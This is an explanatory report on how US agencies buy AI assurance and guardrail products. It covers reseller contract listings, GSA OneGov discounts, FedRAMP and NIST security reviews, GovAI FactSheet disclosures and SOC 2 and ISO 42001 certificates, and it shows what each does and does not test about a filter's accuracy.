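In 2026, Carahsoft announced agreements covering several AI assurance firms. The four in the table sell different things through largely the same contract vehicles. SEWP V is NASA's contract for IT products, which other agencies can use, and ITES-SW2 is the Army's equivalent for software. NASPO ValuePoint belongs to an association of state procurement officials. The remaining vehicles are buying cooperatives that mainly serve local governments, schools and universities.

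| Firm | Announced | GSA Schedule | SEWP V | ITES-SW2 | NASPO ValuePoint | Cooperatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | 7 January | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | TIPS, OMNIA |
| 2Trust.AI | 27 April | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | TIPS, OMNIA, E&I, The Quilt |
| Scale AI | 20 May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | OMNIA |
| ModelOp | 9 September | No | Yes | Yes | No | OMNIA |

Only Scale AI's announcement mentions the GSA Schedule. The other three firms reach federal buyers through contracts that NASA and the Army each run under their own rules. A reseller can choose where to list a product first, so the firms' absence from the Schedule does not show that GSA rejected them.

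Credo AI sells a governance platform. Carahsoft (2026) said in its January announcement that the platform lets agencies audit AI systems, enforce policies and check for bias, and that its design follows the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. 2Trust.AI's platform combines governance with content filtering, so it is partly a guardrail. In its April announcement, Carahsoft (2026) promised agencies "complete control over AI systems". It also said that agencies often need "customized AI oversight that cannot be purchased off the shelf", which seems inconsistent with announcing that the product was now available from seven catalogues.

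The May announcement, Carahsoft's *Scale AI GenAI Platform and Advanced Test & Evaluation Capabilities Now Available* (2026), covers a platform on which agencies build AI agents and a testing service that includes benchmarking, safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. An agency could now buy an AI system and its tests from the same firm on one contract. Carahsoft says the listing shortens purchases "from months to weeks" and supports two White House memoranda on AI. Under one of them, the Vought memorandum, testing is also expected before purchase.

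ModelOp sells a system of record that follows each AI project from proposal to use. ModelOp (2026) wrote that its reseller deal meant agencies could now buy "without a new sole-source justification or a procurement cycle measured in quarters", which would appeal to a busy official. The claim about time is plausible, but the one about justification needs some care because agencies ordering from an existing contract sometimes still have to compare sellers.

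None of the four announcements mentions a government evaluation of the product. ModelOp's, from Carahsoft (2026), lists outside recognition, including from the analyst firms Gartner, Forrester and IDC, and a "Best AI Governance Software Award" from the Netty Awards. Credo AI's cites recognition from Gartner, Forrester and the business magazine Fast Company. An agency may have tested one of these products without the vendor saying so, but vendors that list magazine recognition and industry prizes would probably have mentioned a favourable government test.

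The Army and NASA could not have evaluated these products when they awarded the contracts, because Carahsoft added the products years later. All four announcements give the same Army contract number, and its middle digits show that the Army signed the contract in fiscal year 2020. At that point, the Army was choosing companies to sell software. The NASA contracts are older, with numbers from 2015.

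Other products have followed the same path under names that imply strong assurance. In July 2026, Carahsoft (2026) announced an agreement with Sybal, whose product is called "Proof of Governance". Carahsoft also carries Tumeryk's "AI Trust Score". A buyer who sees either name beside a NASA contract number could easily assume that NASA was involved in the proof or the score.

### OneGov and the pull of price

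For products that many agencies want, GSA has begun to negotiate discounts directly with makers under its OneGov strategy. The agreements mostly operate through the Multiple Award Schedule, and resellers still handle many of the orders. In August 2026, GSA's *OneGov IT* listed 22 discounts, from office software to cloud storage and chatbots. GSA bases the prices on past spending, market research and talks with agencies and industry. The page includes a question about how GSA assesses "pricing and value", and the answer is almost entirely about price.

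The chatbot offers show how strongly price can influence an agency's choice. ChatGPT Enterprise cost an agency $1 for a year under an offer due to expire at the end of September 2026. By late November, GSA listed it at half price on tokens (the small units of text by which AI firms charge) until December 2028. Anthropic's Claude had moved from $1 to a 40% discount on tokens. Google's Gemini was still $0.47 per agency until February 2027, and xAI's Grok was $0.42 until March.

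At those prices an agency has little reason to compare chatbots before trying one, and by the time the offer ends its staff may have built their work around the product. An agency that adopted a chatbot for a dollar without comparing it with others has to choose between them later, when switching is harder. A 50% discount is still generous, but the bill grows with use.

Assurance tools get much less of this help. At least two of the 22 agreements, with the established security firms Palo Alto Networks and Tenable, include tools for securing AI. Palo Alto Networks offers up to 60% off a group of products that includes Prisma AIRS, its security software for AI systems in use, and Tenable offers 65% off a cloud security suite with a component for AI. None of the four firms that Carahsoft announced has an agreement on the list.

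This can distort a budget in two ways. An office comparing guardrails may pick the discounted one because it is cheap and easy to order, even if a specialist's product would suit its messages better. A separate guardrail may also seem too expensive compared with the chatbot it protects. If the pay office can use Gemini under an agreement that costs its whole agency 47 cents, a manager may struggle to justify $60,000 a year for a filter, even though the harm the filter prevents doesn't depend on the chatbot's price.

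GSA keeps brochures out of offers, but the language on its own OneGov page is rather promotional. GSA calls Claude a "cutting-edge AI platform" and credits Perplexity's search tool with "ensuring verifiable sources". A buyer could reasonably take these phrases as GSA's judgement of the products, although GSA cites no tests on the page to support them.

On its buying page, GSA tells agencies to try products with a small group of users and measure the results before buying on a large scale. It also lists USAi, its own suite for evaluating AI models, and tells buyers to use cloud services that have FedRAMP authorization or are seeking it. Since the official terminology changed, the page has used "super intelligence" or "SI" almost everywhere, though the table of offers still has "AI Solutions" in its title. Buyers searching government catalogues for assurance tools may have to try both terms.

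### The case for catalogues

GSA argues for central buying on the grounds that agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software and often paid different prices. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and a single buyer of that size can demand better terms than hundreds of small ones. Central contracts also give agencies common terms on support, patching and access controls. Small offices without a software lawyer benefit most, because they get terms they could not have negotiated alone.

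The time saved may matter as much as the discounts. If 200 offices each spent 30 hours checking a reseller's finances and negotiating licence terms, they would spend 6,000 hours answering the same questions. With a central contract, they could spend some of that time testing tools on their own data.

GSA claims savings of 70% to 90%, though several discounts on its list are smaller. Google's security suite averages 59% off, and the identity-checking firm ID.me offers up to 43% off. These are mostly reductions from list prices, which large customers seldom pay, so the actual saving depends on what each agency paid before. GSA also acknowledges a concern that OneGov could reduce competition and squeeze out small businesses. It responds that agencies can still choose other products, and must still get quotes and document a fair opportunity for sellers when they order.

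A careful buyer can use that last requirement to test competing products. When the pay office asks for quotes, it can require every seller to run its filter on the same hidden set of soldiers' questions and report the errors. The catalogue contract already sets the terms and a starting price, so the office can compare bids mainly on how well the filters work.

GSA intends to move more OneGov agreements from resellers to direct contracts with makers. A maker that holds its own contract has to show GSA its accounts, references and quality controls, so for those products GSA would at least be checking the company that wrote the software. The change will probably affect big suppliers first. Small assurance firms may keep using resellers' existing contracts for years, because they have the most to gain from them.

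## What a security authorization tests

The military pay office cannot switch on the Parapet filter yet, even if Parapet's maker has an awardable video and a reseller. Parapet runs on its maker's cloud servers and would read every question that soldiers send, including any bank details, so the purchase needs two security decisions. FedRAMP, part of GSA, certifies that the cloud service has completed a standard security assessment. The agency then decides whether to grant its own authorization to operate (ATO) for the system that uses the service.

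Until May 2026, FedRAMP also called its own decision an "authorization", and people often confused the two. *What Is FedRAMP Certification?*, a guide from the compliance consultancy Elevate, says FedRAMP has never issued an ATO. In late November, GSA was still telling agencies to ask about a "FedRAMP provisional ATO", although the board that granted provisional approvals no longer exists.

Under the federal statute reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 44 Chapter 36 Section 3613*, agencies presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for use in their own ATOs, but they remain responsible for the security of what they run.

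### Four classes and two routes

FedRAMP sorts certified services into four classes. *From Authorization to Certification*, by Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud services, reports that the classes reflect how much an assessment covered and do not rank services by quality.

A provider can take either of two routes. On the older route, Rev5, the provider documents how it meets a list of security controls from NIST's catalogue. Elevate's *FedRAMP Controls* puts the 2023 list at 323 controls for what is now Class C. The newer route, 20x, replaces the list with a smaller set of "Key Security Indicators", and the provider submits evidence of outcomes, much of it from automated checks. FedRAMP opened 20x to general applications in August (FedRAMP, 2026). The counts in the table come from Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026).

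| Class | Replaces | 20x route in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Seven certifications |
| B | Low | 12 pilot certifications, no full ones |
| C | Moderate | One full certification, for the AI search firm Perplexity, and about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | Not yet open; FedRAMP plans to open it in early 2027 |

Pilot certifications predate the current rules and are easy to confuse with certifications issued under them. In July, Edwards (2026) reported in *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* that Vanta's compliance platform had reached Class C. Since Perplexity's certification in the autumn was the first under the full rules, Vanta's must have come from the pilot. FedRAMP says it began labelling pilot certifications in October on its marketplace, the public list of services that are certified or working towards certification.

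### A guardrail in Class C

Parapet's maker would probably need Class C. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for protecting government chatbots, sets the old Moderate level as the minimum for systems that handle personal information. That includes a filter whose chatbot receives such information, because the filter reads the same messages.

The maker first gets Parapet listed on FedRAMP's marketplace as a product working towards certification, then documents its security measures and hires a FedRAMP-recognised assessor. FedRAMP carries out assessments itself only in extremely rare cases.

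For that assessment, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires the maker to show that each measure exists and works. If the maker's documents describe a firewall that blocks certain traffic, the maker must show the assessor that the firewall is in place and that it actually blocks that traffic. The assessor must examine the measures at a technical level, reading code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots. The maker includes the assessor's findings in the package it sends to FedRAMP, which reviews it and decides whether to certify the service. The assessment is repeated at least once a year and covers every indicator each time.

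FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators, a few of them marked optional. The table shows what some of the 46 would mean for Parapet.

| Area | What the provider must do | Example for Parapet |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limit each user and device to what it needs | A sales manager cannot open soldiers' messages |
| Encryption | Encrypt information or otherwise secure it | A thief who copies the stored messages cannot read them |
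| Logging | Keep central, tamper-resistant logs and review them | The maker can trace who opened a message |
| Patching | Monitor outside software for newly found flaws | The maker hears quickly about a flaw in a code library it uses |
| Incident response | Review its procedures and past incidents | Staff have a working plan when somebody breaks in |
| Recovery | Test whether it can restore the service | The filter comes back after a server failure |

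The checks in a security authorization are all worth making for a guardrail. Its logs collect the most sensitive things people type into a chatbot, which makes them a good target for a thief. Recovery from an outage matters more than for most office software, because when a guardrail goes down the agency must either stop the chatbot or let it run unfiltered.

But none of the 46 indicators measures how much harmful content a guardrail misses or how many ordinary requests it blocks. The rules do require evidence of "effectiveness", but the word refers to the measures that protect the service, such as the firewall, and a hurried buyer could misread it. The assessor has no instruction to test how well Parapet recognises abuse, which is the product's function rather than a protection for the service.

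Suppose the maker replaces Parapet's language model with a cheaper one, and the share of abusive messages it catches falls from 96% to 60%. The maker logs the change, as one indicator requires, and releases the new version through a controlled process, as another recommends. A third indicator calls for automated testing of changes, and the maker's tests confirm that the service starts, answers quickly and rejects users without a password. Parapet could keep its certification while missing ten times as much abuse as before. A conscientious maker would also test how much abuse Parapet catches, but the indicator does not require it.

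Penetration tests, which simulate attacks, have a similar gap. An attacker can reword a threat until the filter lets it through, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that testers therefore have to watch how the AI component behaves inside the larger system, including the decisions and actions that follow from its output.

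FedRAMP has a reasonable case for not testing accuracy. Its job is to protect federal information, and, as with the Tradewinds panels, no single accuracy test would suit every buyer.

### AI overlays from NIST

NIST, whose catalogue underlies both FedRAMP routes, has been working on additions for AI, called overlays, since 2025. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system and adds guidance on applying them. The project's home page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers.

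The most detailed document so far is NIST's (2026) annotated outline, published in January 2026, of the overlay for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. Parts of it would help with Parapet's cheaper model. The outline warns that small configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it would extend the usual change analysis to cover that behaviour. Under another control, an organisation sets quality metrics for a model, including its resilience to known attacks, and does not deploy a model that falls short. A pay office could use that control to require a minimum catch rate. The outline also lists "Information Output Filtering", which seems very close to what a guardrail does, as a possible addition, but gives no guidance on it yet. None of FedRAMP's 46 indicators refers to that control.

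These are still plans. NIST meant to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026, but the January outline was still the newest document on the project page when NIST last updated it on 20 October. The overlay for generative AI, which would suit a chatbot and its filter better, comes later in the series. NIST hopes to finish the set in 2027 if it has the resources.

Even finished overlays may not settle the matter. They concentrate on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a filter that refuses a soldier's harmless question compromises none of these. They are also voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. That could change for military suppliers, since the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance in a new security requirement for AI (*NIST Releases Draft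 Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*). Someone would then have to check compliance, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance with existing AI security standards.

### The agency's own decision

Even after Parapet is certified, an agency official must sign an ATO and accept the risk of one specific use. FedRAMP describes that use as covering the information involved, the chosen configuration, the connections to other systems and the controls that the agency operates itself. FedRAMP tells agencies never to write a standalone ATO for a cloud service, so the pay office's official would authorize the whole chatbot system, including Parapet.

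This decision covers things that no central assessor could know. For example, the pay office may have left Parapet on a setting that records suspicious messages without blocking them, or a clerk may be able to turn the filter off. An official would also be wise to ask for error rates on soldiers' real questions before signing, but an ATO is a decision about security risk, and an official can properly sign one without them.

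After signing the authorization, the agency should read the provider's regular reports and judge whether changes to the service affect the risk it accepted. FedRAMP warns agencies not to expect anyone else to do this monitoring, and adds that inspectors general and GAO commonly fault agencies that neglect it.

For military offices, the defence department also sorts cloud services by impact level, according to how sensitive their information is. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information, Level 5 for more sensitive unclassified information and national security systems, and Level 6 for information classified up to secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, grants cloud services a provisional authorization at a given level. Soldiers' bank details would probably put the pay chatbot at Level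 4, so Parapet's maker would have to meet the department's requirements as well as FedRAMP's. A higher level means the data is better protected, but it doesn't make the filter more accurate.

### A condition of entry

FedRAMP began in 2011, when the Obama administration told agencies to prefer cloud services and needed a way to check them. Agencies had been vetting the same services separately, sometimes reading the federal requirements differently. According to a March 2026 ProPublica investigation, the new programme's promise was to "do once, use many times". FedRAMP approval was valuable to vendors because it could let them sell to many agencies. The Pentagon also required defence contractors to use cloud products that met FedRAMP standards.

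GovRAMP, a non-profit programme formerly called StateRAMP, adapted the federal model for state and local buyers, and Texas runs its own scheme, TX-RAMP. The schemes partly recognise one another. According to Elevate's *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, a product with GovRAMP's "Ready" status also earns the second level of TX-RAMP. A small guardrail firm can thus use one set of security documents in several markets, but anything the first assessor didn't examine will be missing from those documents in every market.

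FedRAMP (2026) in turn lets a provider enter Class A with a recent GovRAMP assessment or a SOC 2 Type II report, which is an auditor's report on a firm's controls. The provider must also address seven of the 46 indicators, but a new check by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor is optional. Class A suits a trial, since a provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class once it has a federal customer. FedRAMP has also said that agencies should add their own protections if they use a Class A service for more than a pilot.

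GSA's buying guidance also accepts cloud providers that are still "in the process of obtaining authorization". Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic and Cisco, had begun the 20x process by early November, as Will reported. A provider has to be on the marketplace before it can apply for certification, so a product can appear there before FedRAMP has received its application. The listing shows some commitment, since the provider must describe how agencies would use the product and demonstrate continuous progress, but it is not evidence that an assessor has found the product secure or begun assessing it.

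FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires agencies to complete the ATO process before using a product, even one that is "in process." But an agency that authorizes a product before certification has less independent evidence, and other agencies may then treat its decision as reassurance.

### Microsoft's government cloud

That happened with GCC High, a Microsoft suite of email and office services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed its history from internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020 after its own review, which led to the product being listed as "in process" on FedRAMP's marketplace. Other agencies and defence firms adopted it while FedRAMP was still reviewing it.

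FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. They started with the email service and never got the detail they asked for. Microsoft had hired two assessment firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos, and a former reviewer said both privately admitted they could not get enough information from the company. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft to start over if it still wanted approval.

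Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new director restarted the review in 2024. The new team reviewed two of the suite's many services, found fundamental problems and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. In its summary, the team cited the effect that refusal would have had on agencies already using the product, a reason unrelated to security.

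The companies dispute much of this. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has since met the conditions. Its liaison to FedRAMP said the programme had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

GSA did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High, but it defended FedRAMP. It said the programme had made "significant reforms" since 2020, and that vendor-paid assessment creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It also said FedRAMP's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. FedRAMP (2025) had similarly described a move away from "trying to eliminate all risk". A 2024 White House memorandum, however, had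 called for a programme capable of rigorous reviews.

GSA's position is consistent with the law, which leaves the final decision to agencies. It is weak in practice because agencies often lack the staff to study a package closely, as ProPublica notes, so they rely on the vendor's claims and on assessors whom the vendor pays. FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget when the investigation appeared.

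GCC High is one product, and it went through an older process. The 20x rules should make it harder for a provider to substitute a white paper for evidence, because assessors must examine the measures themselves. Providers still choose and pay the assessors, but Parapet's maker would have to include the assessor's overall summary, with any failures and disputes, in its certification package. The pay office could read that summary before its official signs.

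## What vendors disclose and what certificates cover

A FedRAMP package contains evidence about Parapet's servers and the people who run them. Buyers have to ask the maker what data it used to train the filter and how often the filter blocks the wrong message. Many American cities and states do this with a standard form called the AI FactSheet. The answers are self-disclosure, meaning that the vendor supplies them and nobody else has checked them. Buyers who want firmer evidence often turn to certificates from outside auditors, but most of these auditors examine the company rather than the product.

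### The GovAI FactSheet

The FactSheet form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that began in San José, California. In 2023 the city's staff asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were hesitant to answer, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Staff in other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November, and the coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). A shared questionnaire from hundreds of agencies is harder for a vendor to ignore than one city's, and it takes less work because the vendor can reuse its answers.

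Agencies use the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* to ask vendors what data they used to train and test a system, how well it performs now and on what measures, and which conditions make errors more likely. Agencies also ask whether customers can stay on the old model when a new one comes out, whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can read the study. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) count 23 open-ended questions on the form in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, the first study of how vendors complete it.

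Full answers to these questions would give a buyer the guardrail's catch rate, its false-alarm rate, a description of the messages used to measure both, and some idea of what happens when the model changes. But vendors answer in open text boxes, and the coalition does not prescribe a measure or a test set. One maker can report the share of abuse its product catches and another the satisfaction of its customers, so a buyer cannot compare the two.

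The GovAI Coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a registry. An earlier sign-up form had vendors pledge to complete and maintain a FactSheet for each AI system they meant to sell to government. An earlier template, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, included a warning that the answers might become public. The coalition also planned an agency-only view of the registry, where officials could report their experience with a vendor's AI. These reports would be valuable because the vendor would not choose which customers wrote them, whereas it can choose the references in a GSA offer.

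In practice, vendors must complete the form to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition reviews submissions mainly for completeness and leaves each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate or technically adequate. Incomplete submissions have evidently passed even this review, since many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was still in progress when asked about their responsible AI strategy.

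### What 39 vendors wrote

Kuehnert and colleagues analysed the 39 completed FactSheets, some public and some restricted, that the coalition had received by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored the FactSheet answers separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They used a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in which 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means partial information and 3 means specific information. The team also spent about 20 hours interviewing 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

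Vendors did best at describing what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 earned the top score for intended use and its limits, with clear accounts of tools that, for example, help process permits or detect urban blight. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the top score. One vendor in the lowest group wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". In a typical middle-scoring answer, the maker of a chatbot for residents said it had trained the system on public government webpages but didn't say which governments had published them.

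Disclosure about performance was worse. The researchers found that 21 FactSheets (22 in their summary of the scores) contained no performance results. In 18 of the 21, the vendor named a measure, such as word error rate for speech transcription, but gave no figure. No answer about performance metrics scored 3. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used a public dataset, so outsiders could not rerun them or compare results across products.

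Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time. Managers would want to know that, but it doesn't show whether the reports are any good. Another vendor, which sells a chatbot for office staff, reported 79.5% precision against its own target of 90%. It scored 2 because it didn't describe its method. Few companies admit to missing their own target on a form that customers may read, and an inattentive buyer might still prefer a rival that claimed "high accuracy" without giving a figure.

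Suppose Parapet's maker wants to sell the filter to a city and reaches the question about performance. These three imaginary answers would score differently under the rubric.

| Score | Parapet's answer | What a buyer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Parapet is highly accurate in internal tests, and customers are very satisfied." | Nothing, except ask again |
| 2 | "Parapet catches 96% of abusive messages." | Ask which messages, and how many ordinary ones it blocks |
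| 3 | "In March our engineers ran version 4 on 5,000 abusive and 5,000 ordinary messages from a named public benchmark. It caught 96% of the first group and wrongly blocked 8% of the second. We repeat the test before each release." | Rerun the test, or run a rival on the same messages |

The third answer is much more useful, but the vendor's claims in it are still unverified. The rubric measures how much a vendor discloses, so a vendor that invented a detailed test would score higher (3) than an honest one that tersely described an excellent filter (1). Kuehnert and colleagues state that they did not audit the products. They also had to decide which questions on the form matched which parts of the rubric, and another team might have matched them differently.

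The sample is also small and unusual. The vendors had volunteered for a transparency scheme, and the interviewees were already engaged with the coalition. Vendors that did not volunteer may well disclose less. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, which could have softened their criticism, although their results reflect poorly on the form.

### Why vendors hold back

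Public records laws were a prominent worry in the interviews. They let people, potentially including a vendor's competitors, request documents the vendor has given to an agency. One vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Such laws often exempt trade secrets, but a small firm without a legal department may not want to rely on the exemption. Vendors were especially protective of their prompts, fine-tuning and the rules of thumb built into their software, and one called its methods "our edge".

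Other vendors did not know the answers. Many build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and cannot see its training data or the licences behind it. Several interviewees suggested adding standard options to the form for the most common models, which would at least save vendors from writing vague descriptions of models they did not build.

The coalition's decision to make FactSheets public and searchable also affected what vendors wrote. A completed form may be the first thing a customer reads about a product, so vendors treated it as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials had little interest in technical detail. A finance specialist in one city said the important thing was how the product solved the problem, and both officials and vendors acknowledged that agencies may lack the staff to interpret a detailed answer.

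These reasons better explain why vendors don't disclose training data than why they don't publish performance figures. A firm that rents its model from OpenAI cannot reveal what OpenAI trained it on, but it can run a thousand messages through its own product and count the mistakes. It could publish the count without revealing its prompts. But rivals could try to beat the figure, customers could complain about it, and a vendor that reports blocking 8% of ordinary messages may look worse than one that reports nothing. No vendor wants to publish first, so the figures are more likely to appear if the buyer requires them from every vendor.

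San Francisco's administrative code requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about AI in use, according to the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. The rule excludes systems used solely for internal administration or cybersecurity, so it would not cover some assurance tools. Because it covers systems already in use, the answers may come too late to help the department that bought the product, though they could help the next one.

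In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) recommend that states require a fact sheet before awarding a contract and again before renewing it, with an update whenever the vendor retrains the model. Current contracts do little to force disclosure. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights and reporting duties. That is about 200 provisions, or slightly less than one per contract on average.

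If the form were mandatory, vendors would probably fill in more of it, but they would still lack access to other companies' training data and could still answer a question about accuracy with "high accuracy." Kuehnert and colleagues warn that mandatory self-disclosure could have many of the same faults as the voluntary kind. They suggest studying whether narrower requirements work better, and point to a New York City law on automated hiring tools that specifies which measure a bias audit must use. A similar rule for guardrails would require vendors to report the catch rate and false-alarm rate on a specified set of messages.

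### The case for talking

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that people expect the FactSheet to advertise a product, support a judgement of its quality, and begin a working relationship between vendor and agency. The first two purposes conflict, because a vendor that is advertising has little reason to describe its product's faults. They do not conclude that agencies should scrap the form, which they think serves the third purpose reasonably well, since an official can use even a poor answer to work out what to ask next.

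One vendor, for instance, wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". This is nearly useless as evidence, but an official can ask who reviews the outputs, how many they see in an hour and how often they overrule the system. Another wrote that poor operating conditions depended entirely on the use case, so an official can ask it to describe the use case. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to treat the form as a trap. *New research*, written by one of the study's authors on techbetter, advises agencies to judge a FactSheet on whether it contains enough to start a useful conversation, and tells vendors not to treat it as a brochure.

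This is sensible advice for an official who already has the form and a vendor willing to talk, but the argument largely overlooks its drawbacks. A vendor's explanation in a meeting helps the agency that attends, but residents and other agencies never see it, and the coalition was partly meant to help agencies be open with their communities about AI. If 50 cities each hold the same conversation with Parapet's maker, they lose most of the benefit of a shared registry. An official without technical training may also leave a friendly conversation more confident in the product without having any more evidence about it.

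San José avoids some of this by treating the form as an early step. According to Kim and Kesari, the city's Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk purchases quickly. For high-risk purchases, it conducts an impact assessment and requires the vendor to complete a FactSheet, which the cybersecurity and privacy teams review. Testing and continued monitoring follow, so a vague answer on the form does less damage.

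### SOC 2 reports

Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as rough signs of a well-run company. The FactSheet has a box where vendors list their certifications, with SOC 2 among the examples.

A SOC 2 report comes from an independent accounting firm that the vendor hires. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. The vendor describes its service and its controls, which are the rules and routines that protect the service and its data. The accountants always examine security, and the vendor can add any of four other categories: availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. In a Type I report, the accountants judge whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

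Suppose Parapet's maker has a rule that employees lose access to customers' messages on the day they leave the company. For a Type II report, the accountants might pick 25 people who left during the year and check when their accounts closed. If two accounts stayed open for a month, the accountants would record these as exceptions. A buyer should ask for the full report, which is usually shared under a confidentiality agreement, because a logo on the maker's website doesn't show the exceptions or the categories the maker left out.

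Nothing in this process requires the accountants to test whether Parapet catches abusive messages. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, which accountants can check in a payroll system by recalculating somebody's pay. They have much less to check a guardrail against, because reasonable people disagree about whether some messages are abusive. They could confirm, without judging whether the labels are correct, that Parapet labels every message once and returns each label to the right customer.

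### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A firm that follows it sets an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses the risks of its systems and keeps reviewing how well these arrangements work. ISO and IEC do not issue certificates themselves, so a firm that wants one hires a certification body, whose auditors read its policies and records and interview its staff. Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

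*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) stresses that this is a standard for management systems and not a technical specification for individual AI systems. Under the standard, a firm is supposed to decide how it will test its AI and keep the results, but the firm sets its own pass mark. Parapet's maker could decide that catching 60% of abuse is enough, measure 62%, file the result and keep its certificate. An auditor might question the target, but the standard sets no minimum catch rate.

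The certificate has one advantage over a test result, because good management should carry over from one version of a model to the next. A firm that routinely tests its changes and records complaints is more likely to notice when a new version gets worse, which matters if an agency will use the service for years.

Buyers also need to check whose certificate it is and what it covers. An organisation chooses the scope of its certificate, so a large company may hold one for a division other than the one that makes the guardrail. A SOC 2 report can belong to the cloud company that hosts a product, and it then covers the host's controls but not the maker's.

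### Certificates for a single product

Kuehnert and colleagues note that public buyers have no comparable certificates for how a model behaves, whether it is biased or whether it suits a particular context. The GovAI Coalition has considered a quality certification. The researchers interviewed officials about a "GovAI Stamp of Approval", with badges at different levels according to the quality of a vendor's FactSheet. They recommend that the coalition not base its certification on FactSheets alone. Such a badge would reward good disclosure, so a vendor could earn the top level by describing in detail a test on which its tool did badly.

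Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has come closer to product certification with a catalogue for assessing individual AI applications. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire, for which an assessor gathers technical evidence on a system's fairness, reliability, transparency, safety and security, data protection, and users' autonomy and control. Autischer and colleagues tried it on software that reads facial expressions, originally part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's emotions. They rebuilt the model so that they could fix any problems found in the assessment.

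The model failed at first, partly because its test data contained too little information about race, age and other characteristics to show whether it worked equally well for everyone. Running the system then exposed further problems, including uneven performance, that a review of documents alone could have missed. After new data and further changes, the model was more accurate and met the criteria the team had examined.

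This is a good argument for assessing products, but the result falls well short of a certificate that a public buyer could rely on. The team covered only two of the six areas, reliability and fairness, and left out others of similar risk for lack of time. The same people built, improved and judged the model. They acknowledge that the catalogue cannot prove compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

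The Act may eventually produce something stronger. Once the EU publishes official technical standards for it, a high-risk system that meets them will be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Those standards were still incomplete when Autischer and colleagues wrote. The Act also lets providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, and a content filter for a pay chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

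### Comparing the evidence

A buyer can sort all these documents by asking who produced the evidence, who checked it and whether it concerns the product's performance.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who checks it | Does it concern how well the product works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | The vendor | The coalition, mainly for completeness | Yes, if the vendor gives results |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm, from the vendor's description and records | The same accounting firm | No, it concerns controls around the service |
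| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body, from the organisation's records | The same certification body | No, it concerns the management of AI work |
| FedRAMP certification | The provider and a recognised assessor | FedRAMP | No, it concerns the security of the cloud service |
| Self-assessment with the Fraunhofer catalogue | The developer | Nobody outside, unless the developer arranges it | Yes, in the areas the developer covers |
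| Independent test of the product | An outside tester | Anyone with access to the method and data | Yes, on the tester's data |
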